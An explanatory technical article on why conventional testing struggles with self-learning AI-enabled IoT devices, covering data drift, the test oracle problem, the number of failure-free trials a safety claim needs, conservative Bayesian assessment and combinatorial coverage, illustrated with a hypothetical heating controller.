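# Why conventional testing fails for AI-enabled Internet of Things systems that keep learning in operation and face enormous input spaces

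## What AI-enabled Internet of Things systems are and what testing assumes about them

The Internet of Things (IoT) consists of physical objects that have sensors or actuators and a network connection, such as thermostats, smartwatches, inhalers, cars and factory machines. A sensor turns something in the physical world into data, and an actuator turns data into physical action, for example by opening a valve. The FDA, the US agency that regulates medical devices, uses a definition that requires an IoT device to have only one sensor or actuator and one network interface. An AI-enabled IoT system is one or more of these devices using a learned model to sense or act on the physical world. A learned model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on numbers called parameters, which a training program has fitted to data, so no programmer wrote its rules.

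In conventional testing, manufacturers run the finished device on chosen inputs before release and compare what it does with what it should do. This works well for a thermostat that turns a burner on below 19 °C and off above 21 °C. A tester can read the rule, try a few temperatures on each side of the two thresholds, and expect the thermostat to behave the same way ten years later. A learned model has no such rule to read, the inputs that matter are harder to identify, and in some products the model keeps changing after sale. Passing a test is therefore weaker evidence that such a product will behave correctly, and researchers have proposed supplementing tests with other methods, including mathematical proofs and monitors that run alongside the model.

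### From sensor to burner and back

Suppose, as an invented example, that a company sells a networked heating controller to 100,000 homes. The controller reads ten quantities: room temperature, outdoor temperature, humidity, the temperatures of the water leaving and returning to the boiler, movement in the room, whether a window is open, the temperature the household has set, the time of day and the price of gas. Every few minutes, a learned model uses these readings to compute how hard the burner should run. The burner heats the water, which warms the room. The room sensor's reading then rises, which changes the next computation. Each night the controller retrains the model on data from its own household, so the models in a draughty cottage and a top-floor flat end up with different parameters.

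Devices with different jobs contain the same loop. A wearable heart monitor records the heart's electrical signal, a model classifies each stretch as normal or abnormal, and an alert goes to the wearer or a doctor, whose response affects the heart. An industrial sensor bolted to a fan measures the fan's motion, and a model triggers a shutdown when the motion differs too much from normal. *What changes after deployment?* (Pavan, Pezzarossa and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 70 works on learning inside very small devices, including research versions of both models, one trained from scratch for an individual heart and one that adapts to the fan it monitors.

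In a cyber-physical system, software and physical processes act on each other in a loop. The system's output can depend on the whole history of inputs, and *System Design in the Era of IoT* (Sifakis, 2018) uses this property to separate simple components from harder ones. The heating controller might respond sensibly to every reading on a February evening and still switch the burner on and off every few minutes, because each correction reaches the radiators just as the next one begins. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) notes that whole systems often fail through a sequence of individually plausible decisions, or through parts that interact badly. A high score for the model alone therefore does not establish that the device behaves correctly.

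### Frozen, updated and self-learning products

In some products, the model is frozen after sale, so its parameters never change. The FDA calls such a model "locked", meaning that it always gives the same output for the same input and does not change with use.

To update a product, the maker trains a new version, tests it and sends it out over the network. Standards for critical systems long prohibited even that. Under the rules Sifakis described, nobody may modify a product once it is on sale, and aircraft makers buy enough microprocessors in advance for an estimated fifty years of production. He wrote that Tesla's monthly software updates breached those rules.

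A self-learning product changes its parameters on the deployed device, using data the device receives in use, as happens every night in the 100,000 homes. An early FDA discussion paper on medical software explained that, after distribution, such an algorithm may therefore give a different output from the one first cleared for the same inputs. The algorithms the FDA had cleared up to then were typically locked.

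Updating and learning in operation are less distinct than these labels suggest. According to *Contrastive Continual Learning for Model Adaptability in Internet of Things* (Chathoth, 2026), an IoT model can learn on the device, on a gateway that serves several devices in a building, or in the cloud, where a coordinator can combine changes from many sites, validate the result and roll it back. The FDA's glossary entry for continual machine learning describes changes that typically go through a well-defined validation process, a description that would also cover some ordinary updates. For testing, the useful distinction is whether anyone examines the new parameters before they control something. In the heating example, the model retrains at three in the morning and runs the burner at six without anyone checking it.

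### Specification, verification, validation

A specification is a precise statement of what a system must or must not do, such as "The burner must be off whenever the water leaving it is hotter than 85 °C." "Keep the house comfortable" is too vague to be a specification. Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, and validation checks whether the system and the specification fit the real need and surroundings. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the US National Academies, describes this as the difference between building the system correctly and building the right system. A heating controller could pass every verification test and still fail validation because its specification didn't account for households with a newborn keeping the heating on all night.

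People use both "validation" and "verification" in more than one sense. Machine-learning engineers often use "validation" for the stage where they choose between candidate models. The FDA avoids this usage because its regulations give the word a legal definition. Sifakis reserves "verification" for exhaustive checking and contrasts it with testing. The National Academies use the word more broadly, to include both testing and "formal verification", which proves mathematically that a model of the system meets its specification for every input in a stated set.

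Learned models do not fit this scheme well. Sifakis pointed out that nobody develops them from written requirements on how a dog looks different from a cat, and he concluded that establishing their safety under existing standards is problematic. According to the National Academies, a set of training examples takes the place of the written specification. Such a specification is always incomplete because nobody can collect data for every combination of inputs.

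A test oracle is the means of deciding whether an observed output was correct, such as a table of expected results, a second program, a measuring instrument or a person. The input space contains every input, and every sequence of inputs, that the system could receive. An operational profile describes how often each kind of input occurs in real use. Mild evenings with someone at home make up much of the heating controller's profile. A night at −20 °C with a window open and a faulty outdoor sensor is rare, but the pipes may freeze under those conditions.

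### Drift

Write $x$ for the readings that a model receives and $y$ for the output that would have been correct. At time $t$ the two have a joint distribution $p_t(x, y)$, which gives the probability of each combination of readings and correct output. Pavan and colleagues assume that this distribution stays constant until the moment of deployment, $T$, and may change from then on. Drift is any such change. Because

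$$p_t(x, y) = p_t(x)\,p_t(y \mid x),$$

it can enter in two places. A hard winter alters $p_t(x)$, since readings that used to be rare become common. New loft insulation alters $p_t(y \mid x)$: the same ten readings now call for a smaller flame. The FDA's term "data drift" covers only the input side. The distinction has practical weight, because software can detect unusual readings from the readings alone, but to detect a changed relation it needs some evidence of what the right output was.

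Chathoth lists the seasons, ageing devices, firmware updates and changes in people's routines among the causes of change in IoT data. Training data can also differ from operating conditions from the first day. The National Academies trace some of these mismatches to training data that omit some real conditions or come from a simulator. Others arise when cases that were rare in training are common in use, for example when a hospital that treats many veterans or rural patients installs an imaging system trained at a university hospital.

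Pavan and colleagues sort the possibilities into three patterns.

| Pattern | What happens to $p_t(x, y)$ | Example from Pavan and colleagues | In the heating controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| One change at installation | It differs from the training data at time $T$, then stays constant | A voice device that learns its owner's chosen wake word once | The house loses heat faster than the homes in the training data |
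| Continuing change | It changes repeatedly, and old knowledge loses its value | A pressure sensor whose measurements drift with its surroundings | The outdoor sensor ages and reads slightly too warm |
| New tasks added over time | It changes as new tasks arrive, and old knowledge must survive | A brain-signal interface that learns additional movement commands | The household adds underfloor heating to its radiators |

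Continuing change and the arrival of new tasks have the same mathematical definition, but they differ in whether old knowledge is still worth keeping. A model should discard last year's calibration of an ageing sensor, while a heating controller that takes on an underfloor circuit must still run the radiators. Researchers call the loss of an old skill during training on a new one catastrophic forgetting. It can be hard to tell which case applies when conditions change with the seasons. Nightly retraining through the summer favours parameters that suit warm weather. If the learning method treats winter data as out of date, the model may have lost much of what it learned the previous winter by the time of the first frost.

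### The four assumptions behind a passed test

Conventional testing assumes that the system in use is the same as the one tested, that test inputs resemble real ones, that testers can cover the inputs that matter, and that someone can tell a right output from a wrong one. These assumptions can fail separately. For example, a heart monitor that doesn't learn in operation stays identical to the tested unit, but its inputs may stop resembling the test inputs as its wearer's health changes. A home controller that keeps learning can become different from the tested unit even when its inputs are what the maker expected.

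If a product is frozen at release, the system in use is the same one that was tested. This is also true of an updated product if the maker repeats the tests for each version. A system that learns in operation, however, keeps changing after it is tested. If 100,000 homes each retrain their model nightly, they produce 36.5 million successive models in a year, and the maker tested only the model they all started from. As Pavan and colleagues put it, the model that will run on the device does not yet exist at the time of evaluation. Researchers work around this by feeding the learning method a stream of held-out recorded data and measuring performance as the model adapts. Such a trial gives evidence of how the method performs on the recorded histories, but each home will produce its own history after deployment.

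To make test inputs resemble real ones, a maker has to know the operational profile and sample from it. ISTQB's *Certified Tester AI-Testing Syllabus* (2026), the teaching standard of an international body that certifies software testers, calls for a statistically significant sample of scenarios from the relevant operational data. The heating company could record a winter in 200 volunteers' homes, but volunteers may not live like everyone else. Drift also makes even a good sample outdated, for frozen models as much as for any other. The National Academies found that learned components, particularly those meant to recognise unfamiliar inputs, rely on the training data varying in all the important ways that unfamiliar inputs will later vary. Nobody can check before deployment whether the training data meets this condition.

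Test coverage depends on how many untested inputs each test can represent. In the simple thermostat, every temperature below 19 °C goes through the same line of code, so a test at 15 °C represents the rest. The corresponding assumption for a learned model is smoothness, meaning that an input between two training examples should get an output between theirs. According to the National Academies, safety depends on some assumption of this kind, and some learning algorithms have inherent difficulty meeting it. When a system combines ten readings and follows them over hours, many possible inputs lie between one test and the next. A model may also depend on a cue that no tester thought to vary. The National Academies mention an image classifier that distinguished bears from dogs largely by the snow in the background.

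The difficulty of telling right outputs from wrong ones is called the test oracle problem, and *Guidelines on the testing of AI-based systems* (2020), from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, ranks it as the main challenge in the field. The room temperature an hour later shows whether the house got warm, but not whether a smaller flame would have done as well, and households disagree about what counts as warm. Testers have partial remedies, several of which ISTQB lists. They can accept any output within an agreed range, ask an expert, or compare two versions of a system. In metamorphic testing, they check a relation between outputs, so they need no exact answer. For example, if the outdoor temperature falls and nothing else changes, the burner should not run less. Standards bodies continue to adapt older methods. ISO/IEC's *Overview of testing AI systems* (2025) gives requirements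 and guidance for applying an existing series of software-testing standards to AI, with techniques chosen according to risk.

Learning in operation weakens these remedies too. ISTQB warns that correct behaviour can itself change as a self-learning system adapts, so expected results drawn up before release can quickly become invalid. New ones are hard to obtain in the field. Pavan and colleagues found that researchers working on new learning methods uniformly assume enough data with known correct answers, which real deployments rarely supply. A household that cannot provide correct answers for testing also lacks them for the nightly retraining.

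## Statistical theory on how much testing a safety claim needs

Suppose the heating company's controller no longer changes, its tests are a random sample from the operational profile, and its testers recognise every wrong output. The assumptions behind a passed test then hold, and what the company can claim depends on how many tests it has run. Dangerous failures should be very rare, and showing that they are takes many tests.

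### Counting trials without a failure

Let $p$ be the probability that a device fails dangerously in one trial. A trial could be an hour of operation, a mile of driving or a single decision. If the trials are independent, so that the result of one does not alter the chances in the next, the probability that $n$ trials all pass is $(1-p)^n$. To claim with confidence $C$ that the failure probability is below $p$, a tester needs enough trials to make a clean run unlikely for any worse device. That means $(1-p)^n \le 1-C$, or

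$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, and $\ln 0.05$ is close to $-3$. Therefore, 95% confidence requires about $3/p$ trials without a failure, and 99% confidence requires about $4.6/p$.

To claim less than one dangerous failure per million hours, the heating company needs about 3 million hours of operation without such a failure. That is 342 years on one controller, or 30 hours on 100,000 identical ones. If one dangerous failure occurs, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million hours.

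The most widely cited calculation of this kind concerns self-driving cars. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, asked how far such cars would have to drive to show that they were as safe as human drivers. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, rework the RAND figures. In 2013, the US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, so $p = 1.09 \times 10^{-8}$ per mile and

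$$n \approx \frac{2.996}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles without a death.}$$

A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to cover about 275 million miles. The RAND method requires about 5 billion miles to support a claim that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers, assuming deaths occur at the rate that claim implies.

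Less demanding claims are practical to test. Showing that a failure probability is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 trials, which the maker of a room-occupancy sensor could run in a few weeks. But a product sold in large numbers may need a stricter target than its makers first suppose. The 100,000 controllers together run for 877 million hours a year, so a rate of one dangerous failure per million hours would mean 877 a year. To expect fewer than one a year, the company needs a rate of about one per billion hours, and the whole fleet would have to run for three years without a failure to demonstrate it.

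### Targets beyond the reach of testing

One per billion hours is also the usual target for catastrophic failures in civil aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this target is not excessive, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that meets it still has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long it would take to test a flight computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. The expected wait for the first failure is 1.14 million years with one computer on test and 114 years with 10,000, and a single failure would still give only a rough estimate of the rate.

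Engineers had hoped to shorten testing by repairing each fault as it appeared and extrapolating the improvement, but repairs bring diminishing returns. Butler and Finelli tried this approach on data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure probability fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 per input over six versions. If the trend continued, the program would meet the flight target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini saw the same pattern in tests of a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total running time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up first, leaving those that rarely cause failures. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in roughly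 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and the only way Littlewood and Strigini saw to rule that out was another long run without failure.

Another idea was to have separate teams write versions of the same program and use the output that most versions agree on. If each of three versions fails once in a million executions, and they fail independently, two of them will fail together only about three times in a trillion. Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would allow. One reason is that some inputs are harder than others for every team to handle correctly. Models trained on similar data could easily share weaknesses too, and measuring directly how often they fail together takes as much testing as checking the original safety claim.

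Butler and Finelli found an exception for slow systems that a computer can test quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing are enough even for the flight target. At one input a minute, testing would take 1,900 years. A heating controller that decides every five minutes makes 36 million decisions in 3 million hours, which a computer could test in 42 days at the same speed. However, each decision affects the room's temperature and therefore the next readings, so the company would also have to simulate the house, and the result would apply only to houses like the simulated ones. Simulations designed to produce rare events more often can shorten testing further, but their results have the same limitation.

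### What the assessor believed beforehand

The 95% in these calculations means that a device with exactly the unacceptable failure rate would pass the test one time in twenty. The probability that a device that has passed is safe need not be 95%, because it also depends on how plausible safety was before the test. In Bayesian statistics, an assessor expresses this earlier belief as a probability distribution over possible failure rates, called the prior, and uses the test results to update it to a posterior.

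Littlewood and Strigini first worked through the case of an assessor with no useful prior knowledge. After $t_0$ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving a further $t$ hours is then

$$R(t) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

A controller that has run for a year without a dangerous failure has an even chance of lasting another year. For a 95% chance, it would need 19 years without such a failure. For an even chance of surviving a billion hours, it would need to have already run for a billion hours without one. In one example of a strong prior, an assessor who wants a median time to failure of a million hours, but will test for only a thousand, must essentially believe the million-hour figure before testing begins.

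Prior knowledge can therefore provide most of the support for a safety claim, but an assessor who specifies a complete prior distribution usually adds assumptions that no evidence supports. With few or no failures in the data, those assumptions can determine the conclusion. Conservative Bayesian inference, developed by researchers at City, University of London and elsewhere, avoids this by requiring only a few justified statements from the assessor. Of all the priors consistent with those statements, it uses the one that gives the claim the least support.

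Zhao and colleagues extended the method to systems that sometimes fail in testing. Let $X$ be a car's unknown probability of a fatal event per mile. Before road testing, the assessor commits to

$$\Pr(X \le \varepsilon) = \theta, \qquad \Pr(X \ge p_l) = 1.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the developers' safety goal, and $\theta$ is the assessor's confidence that they have reached it. The floor $p_l$ is a rate that no car can beat, because tyres burst and engines fail however good the software is. Their theorem covers $k$ fatal events in $n$ miles. Let $L(x) = x^k(1-x)^{n-k}$, the probability of such a test record for a car whose true rate is $x$. For any claimed bound $p$ above $\varepsilon$, the lowest posterior confidence that $X \le p$ is

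$$\frac{\theta\,L(x_1)}{\theta\,L(x_1) + (1-\theta)\,L(x_3)}.$$

The worst prior puts all its weight on two failure rates for the car. The first, $x_1$, meets the goal and is the rate between $p_l$ and $\varepsilon$ that makes the test record least likely. The second, $x_3$, is the unacceptable rate that makes the record most likely. For a bound tighter than $\varepsilon$, the guaranteed confidence is zero however long the test lasts, because the assessor's statements give no reason to expect a failure rate below the goal.

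When there are no fatal events, $x_1 = \varepsilon$ and $x_3 = p$, and solving for the mileage gives

$$n \approx \frac{1}{p-\varepsilon}\,\ln\frac{C(1-\theta)}{(1-C)\,\theta}.$$

Zhao and colleagues set a goal of 100 times safer than human drivers and a floor of $10^{-15}$ per mile. They published the clean-run figures for the classical method and for prior confidence of 10% and 90%. The remaining rows below come from putting other values into the same formulas.

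| Prior confidence that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers | Fatal events in testing | Miles needed to claim parity with human drivers at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Not used (classical formula) | 0 | 275 million |
| 10% | 0 | 476 million |
| 50% | 0 | 273 million |
| 90% | 0 | 69 million |
| Not used (classical formula) | 1 | 435 million |
| 90% | 1 | 1.56 billion |

With 90% prior confidence, the required mileage falls to a quarter of the classical figure. An assessor who was already 95% confident would need no miles, since the test only has to raise confidence from $\theta$ to $C$. A single death increases the requirement to more than three times the classical one, because a death is so unlikely in a car that meets the goal that it is strong evidence the car does not. Raising the floor $p_l$ a thousandfold lowers the requirement to about 920 million miles, and even a floor as high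 as the goal itself leaves it near 500 million, still above 435 million. These totals also assume that nobody changes the car after the death. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) notes that a redesign could make the earlier data obsolete.

The argument then depends on justifying the 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest using simulation, a record of similar systems, and above all a simple safety subsystem that contains no machine learning, such as one that brings the car to a stop. Engineers can verify such a subsystem by established methods. A company's record is harder to use. Littlewood and Strigini showed that if a development method has succeeded on all $m$ earlier products, and the assessor knows nothing else, the probability that it succeeds on the next is $(m+1)/(m+2)$. Eight successes out of eight would give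 the required 90%. But it would take about 27 billion clean miles to confirm by the classical formula that even one earlier car had reached the hundredfold goal.

Makers could instead count how often human drivers in test cars take over when something goes wrong, since takeovers are more frequent than accidents. The takeover rate has fallen over the years, but Zhao and colleagues reject it as a measure of safety. Nervous drivers take over unnecessarily, and both car and driver can miss a danger that happens to pass without consequence. Takeovers may also become rarer partly because drivers grow less alert as the car improves. A heating company would have a similar problem if it counted how often households override their controller.

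### Trials that pass or fail together

If the 30-hour trial on 100,000 controllers takes place during a mild April weekend, no controller is exposed to a hard frost, so a fault that occurs only in those conditions will not appear. The trials are then not independent, and 100,000 passes may provide little more evidence of safety than one.

*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) examines how much doubts about independence matter. Its model has two unknowns, the probability $x$ that a trial fails and the probability $\lambda$ that a failure follows a failure. When $\lambda = x$, the trials are independent. When $\lambda = 1$, every trial has the same result as the first, so the chance of a run with no failures is $1-x$ regardless of its length. If $x$ is 1 in 10,000, the system then has a 99.99% chance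 of passing every trial, whether there are ten or ten million.

In the paper's example, the assessor thinks there is a 5% chance that results cluster in this way. As clean tests accumulate, the lowest justifiable confidence in the system rises to a peak and then falls towards zero. It falls because the worst-case prior assigns the clustering to bad systems, and clustered trials can go on passing indefinitely. If trials are independent, any system with a non-zero failure rate should eventually fail, so a long enough clean run is improbable even for a good system. Nobody has to hold the worst-case prior, but it shows the assessor which possibilities the tests have not excluded, such as test cases that are too easy or a test oracle that misses failures.

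A follow-up study, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022), identifies when the fall does not occur. It considers a nuclear protection system so simple that it might contain no faults. A faultless system never fails, so one would expect it to produce a long clean run. If the assessor gives 70% probability to faultlessness and 5% to clustering, confidence levels off at about 93%. Salako and Zhao do not extend the possibility of faultlessness to self-driving software, because it relies on imperfect machine learning. For the same reason, faultlessness is hard to defend for the heating controller's model, though it might apply to a simple cut-off that turns the burner off at 85 °C. They also found that a few isolated failures can leave an assessor more confident than none, provided that a long run of successes follows, because a failure followed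 by a success shows that the trials do not all share one result.

### What a failure log leaves out

A worst-case calculation is conservative only for a particular claim, body of evidence and statistical model. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, stress that the prior giving the lowest confidence in a bound on the failure rate differs from the prior giving the lowest probability of future failure-free operation. Zhao and colleagues had shown that using the wrong prior makes the result too optimistic.

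In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (August 2026) found that missing detail in the data can also have this effect. They studied a component that watches a self-driving car's planned movements and either allows them or intervenes. It can fail by raising a false alarm, with probability $P$, or by missing a real danger, with probability $Q$. A detailed log records the two kinds of failure separately, while a coarse log records only their total. The assessor wants 95% confidence that $P+Q$ is below some bound, and starts 90% confident that the component has met a much stricter target.

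Both logs lead to the same conclusion if the component never fails, but to very different conclusions after one failure. In one of the paper's cases, the component makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then one mistake. To regain 95% confidence, the assessor then needs roughly 10 billion further correct decisions with the coarse log, or about 10 trillion with the detailed log.

Suppose the mistake was a missed danger. A sceptic can argue that a good component's few errors would nearly all be false alarms, so a missed danger would be almost impossible. The miss is then strong evidence that the component is bad. An assessor with only the coarse log cannot make this argument, and the supposedly worst-case calculation leaves it out. The thousandfold difference also assumes that the assessor can set a minimum for each kind of failure, here $10^{-15}$. If the evidence supports only a minimum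 for the total, then with the detailed log a single failure reduces the guaranteed confidence to zero, and no number of later successes restores it.

The remedy is to repeat the detailed calculation for every possible split of the failures and keep the lowest result. Two failures of unknown type could be two false alarms, two missed dangers, or one of each. The study's targets are illustrative rather than derived from accident rates, so the size of the gap matters less than its direction. The maker of a connected heart monitor should therefore record whether each error was a false alert or a missed abnormality.

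That record is hard to collect because the component changes what happens next when it intervenes. A safe outcome after braking, for example, does not show that braking was necessary. Someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without the intervention, usually by simulation. The study assumes that these reconstructions are correct.

### An unchanging system in an unchanging setting

All these calculations assume a finished system with a fixed failure probability in stable conditions. Car makers update their cars throughout road testing, but Zhao and colleagues explicitly make this assumption for their mileage figures. They defend it as a first approximation where a simple safety subsystem keeps the overall failure rate low and steady while the learned parts change. Butler and Finelli noted that if the failure probability varies over time, testers must estimate it separately for each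 period of interest, which requires even more testing. Salako and Muhammad limit their 2026 results to the period between one significant update or change of surroundings and the next.

A statistical test result depends on a stable environment as much as on stable software. Littlewood and Strigini observed that the same operating system could be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to convert a result from one environment to another. A statistical test of a controller therefore has to draw whole sequences of readings from the operational profile, and its result holds only while that profile stays the same.

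The self-learning version of the controller breaks the first condition because it retrains every night. The 30-hour trial would include at least one retraining, after which the company would be testing 100,000 different models. To add their hours together, the company would need a separate argument that each new model is at least as safe as the one before it, and that one home's model is as safe as another's. Without that argument, each model has at most 24 hours of evidence before the next retraining replaces it. By the $3/p$ rule, 24 hours without a dangerous failure supports only the claim that the model fails dangerously less than once every eight hours.

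## Counting the inputs and what a sample of them can cover

Random tests mostly draw common inputs, so they rarely include a freezing night with a window open and a faulty sensor. A tester can choose such inputs deliberately, but there are far too many to try them all. If each of the heating controller's ten readings can take ten values, there are $10^{10}$ possible sets of readings. A computer running 1,000 tests a second would take 116 days to test them all. If the controller's decisions depend on the last six sets of readings, it can receive $(10^{10})^6 = 10^{60}$ different sequences, and testing them all at the same speed would take about $3 \times 10^{49}$ years.

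The real count is higher. A thermometer that covers −20 to 40 °C in steps of 0.1 °C has 601 possible values rather than ten. Six messages sent over a wireless network can arrive in 720 different orders, and some may arrive late or not at all. In the self-learning version, the output also depends on everything the model has learned from since installation. A year of readings taken every five minutes contains 105,120 sets, so the number of possible histories has more than a million digits.

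A single input from a camera or microphone can take a huge number of values. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, each one of 256 shades, has about $10^{1888}$ possible versions. One second of sound, recorded as 16,000 samples with 65,536 possible levels each, has more than $10^{77{,}000}$.

Testers usually begin by dividing each variable's range into classes and testing one value from each. This assumes that the result does not depend on which value the tester picks from a class, which *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (Wiesbrock and Großmann, 2024) calls the uniformity hypothesis. In the paper's example of a car's brakes, one class contains all speeds from 30 to 80 km/h, so a test at 35 km/h should give the same result as one at 72 km/h. Dividing each of the controller's ranges into ten classes makes it reasonable to describe each sensor with ten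 values, but it still leaves $10^{10}$ momentary states.

### Covering combinations instead of whole inputs

Combinatorial testing has a more modest goal. It requires every combination of values of any $t$ variables to appear in at least one test, whatever values the other variables have. With $k$ variables of $v$ values each, the number of such combinations is

$$\binom{k}{t} v^t.$$

The controller's ten sensors form 45 pairs, and each pair has 100 combinations of values, which makes 4,500 in total. A single test sets all ten sensors at once, so it covers 45 of these combinations, one for each pair. Covering all 4,500 therefore takes at least 100 tests.

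| Variables combined ($t$) | Combinations to cover | Combinations in one test | Fewest possible tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 4,500 | 45 | 100 |
| 3 | 120,000 | 120 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 2,100,000 | 210 | 10,000 |
| 6 | 210,000,000 | 210 | 1,000,000 |

A covering array is a set of tests that covers every $t$-way combination. Real arrays are larger than the minimum because some combinations inevitably appear more than once. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) puts the excess at a factor of up to two or three in practice, growing with the logarithm of the number of variables. For 20 variables with ten values each, exhaustive testing would take $10^{20}$ tests, while about 20,000 could cover every four-way combination. Covering all pairs for a system of that size took between 180 and 231 tests in a comparison of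 tools reproduced in *A Review of Pair-wise Testing* (Sanchez, 2016).

Sanchez also describes a trial on an application with about 112 million possible input combinations. Testers who chose cases from experience found ten defects after 1,090 tests, while a set of tests covering every pair of input values found the same ten after 19. This was one scenario in one application, and the result could differ where testers know the software better.

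A tester who cannot run a complete array can report $t$-way coverage, the share of all $t$-way combinations that the tests contain. Fifty tests of the controller can reach at most 50% two-way coverage and 5% three-way coverage.

### How many variables a software fault needs

Covering all pairs is only useful if pairs are enough to trigger most failures. Between 1999 and 2004, researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and their colleagues checked this by using fault reports to count the conditions that had to hold together for each failure to occur. If a microwave oven fails when the power is on "High" and the time is 20 minutes, the count is two.

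The evidence closest to connected devices comes from 15 years of US medical device recalls. Of 342 recalls involving software, 109 had reports detailed enough to count the conditions that triggered the flaw. Testing all pairs of settings could have detected 97% of those flaws. Only three needed more than two conditions, and the most complex needed four. In early releases of the Mozilla web browser and Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of documented failures, and none needed more than six. Kuhn and colleagues found the same general pattern in 329 error reports from a NASA system for managing scientific data. They had thought faults surviving into finished products might be harder to trigger than those found during development, but the data did not show this.

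All-pairs testing was less effective for some software. In tests of an expert system that planned operations for NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft, it found over 80% of two classes of planning flaws but only about half of the flaws in the planning engine and its interfaces.

NIST's *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures* lists six sets of data in which the most variables involved in any one failure ranged from four to six, although one set used faults that researchers had planted. It calls the evidence "certainly not conclusive". NIST's *Our Research Program* later stated that no failure in thousands of reports had involved more than six variables. On this basis, NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* describes testing all four-way to six-way combinations as "effectively exhaustive", but acknowledges that this cannot guarantee finding every defect.

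The pattern makes sense for software that people write as rules, because a programmer seldom puts more than a few conditions in one rule. If the rule for high power and 20 minutes is wrong, it fails every time, whatever the other settings are, so one test containing that pair is enough to find the fault.

Even for ordinary software, Kuhn and colleagues warned that the method may work less well when behaviour depends on sequences of events, as it often does in real-time systems. They also noted that testers must first divide continuous variables into classes. In *The Relationship between Software Bug Type and Number of Factors Involved in Failures* (2016), Ratliff, Kuhn and colleagues found that bugs that are hard to reproduce because they depend partly on indirect factors tend to involve more variables.

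A fault can depend on a sequence of readings. Suppose the heating controller's burner misbehaves only when three sensors have particular values in each of three successive readings. If a tester treats each sensor's value in each reading as a separate variable, this is a nine-way combination. Covering all nine-way combinations would take at least a billion tests, or about 12 days at 1,000 a second. Many of those tests would also contain physically impossible sequences, such as a room cooling by 20 °C in five minutes.

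### Learned models fail in less tidy combinations

A neural network, the most common kind of learned model in these studies, computes its output by combining all its inputs through many layers of weighted sums, so there is no obvious reason for its failures to depend on only a few variables. *M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) measured how often combinations of changes cause failures that simpler tests miss. It used 1,500 questions about photographs, with five kinds of change to the photograph, such as blur and brightness, and five to the wording, such as typing errors. Each change had four strengths, so every question had 40 versions with one change and 400 that combined a photograph change with a wording change. Four models gave 2.6 million answers in total.

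For two of the models, versions of Qwen with 7 and 8 billion parameters, 540 and 658 questions passed in their original form and with each change applied alone. Yet 29% and 26% of these questions failed under at least one combination of changes. In one case, a model correctly answered "Black" when the photograph was slightly blurred, and again when the question contained a few wrong characters. With both changes, it answered "Brown". Under 0.6% of the combined tests failed, but the failures were spread over many questions. When Wan and Wang reran the failures, about 90% happened again, so random variation explains few of them.

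To apply all-pairs testing, the researchers treated the kind and strength of each change as four variables. Covering every pair of values then takes 25 of the 400 combinations. On average, sets of 25 chosen this way found 53% and 57% of the affected questions for the two Qwen models. Choosing 25 at random would find about 43%, and running the strongest changes first found 65% and 68%. An order based on where other models had failed did best, at about 80%.

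All-pairs testing therefore beat random choice, but it missed more than 40% of the affected questions, compared with 3% of the flaws in the medical device data. These percentages are not strictly comparable, because one is based on questions and the other on faults in code. Larger models might also do better. But the failures depended on particular combinations of all four variables, and covering every such combination here would require all 400 tests.

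Another use of combinatorial coverage is to compare two sets of data. Let $A^t$ be the set of $t$-way combinations that appear in data $A$, and likewise for $B$. The share of $A$'s combinations missing from $B$ is

$$\mathrm{SDCC}^t(A,B) = \frac{|A^t \setminus B^t|}{|A^t|},$$

where SDCC stands for set difference combinatorial coverage. A maker could use it to check whether conditions in the field include combinations that the training data lacked.

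Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, tried this on handwritten digits. They trained a network on 9,000 upright images and tested it on images rotated by up to 90 degrees. They described each image by four variables: the digit, whether it contained a closed loop, how dark the image was, and where the image fell on a map of 25 regions produced by a second network trained to compress the images. They used $t = 2$ and called an image covered if every pair of its values also appeared in the upright images.

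| Rotation | Overall accuracy | Covered images out of 10,000 | Accuracy on covered images | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 95% | 9,839 | 96% | 81% |
| 30° | 75% | 9,625 | 76% | 51% |
| 45° | 44% | 8,317 | 49% | 18% |
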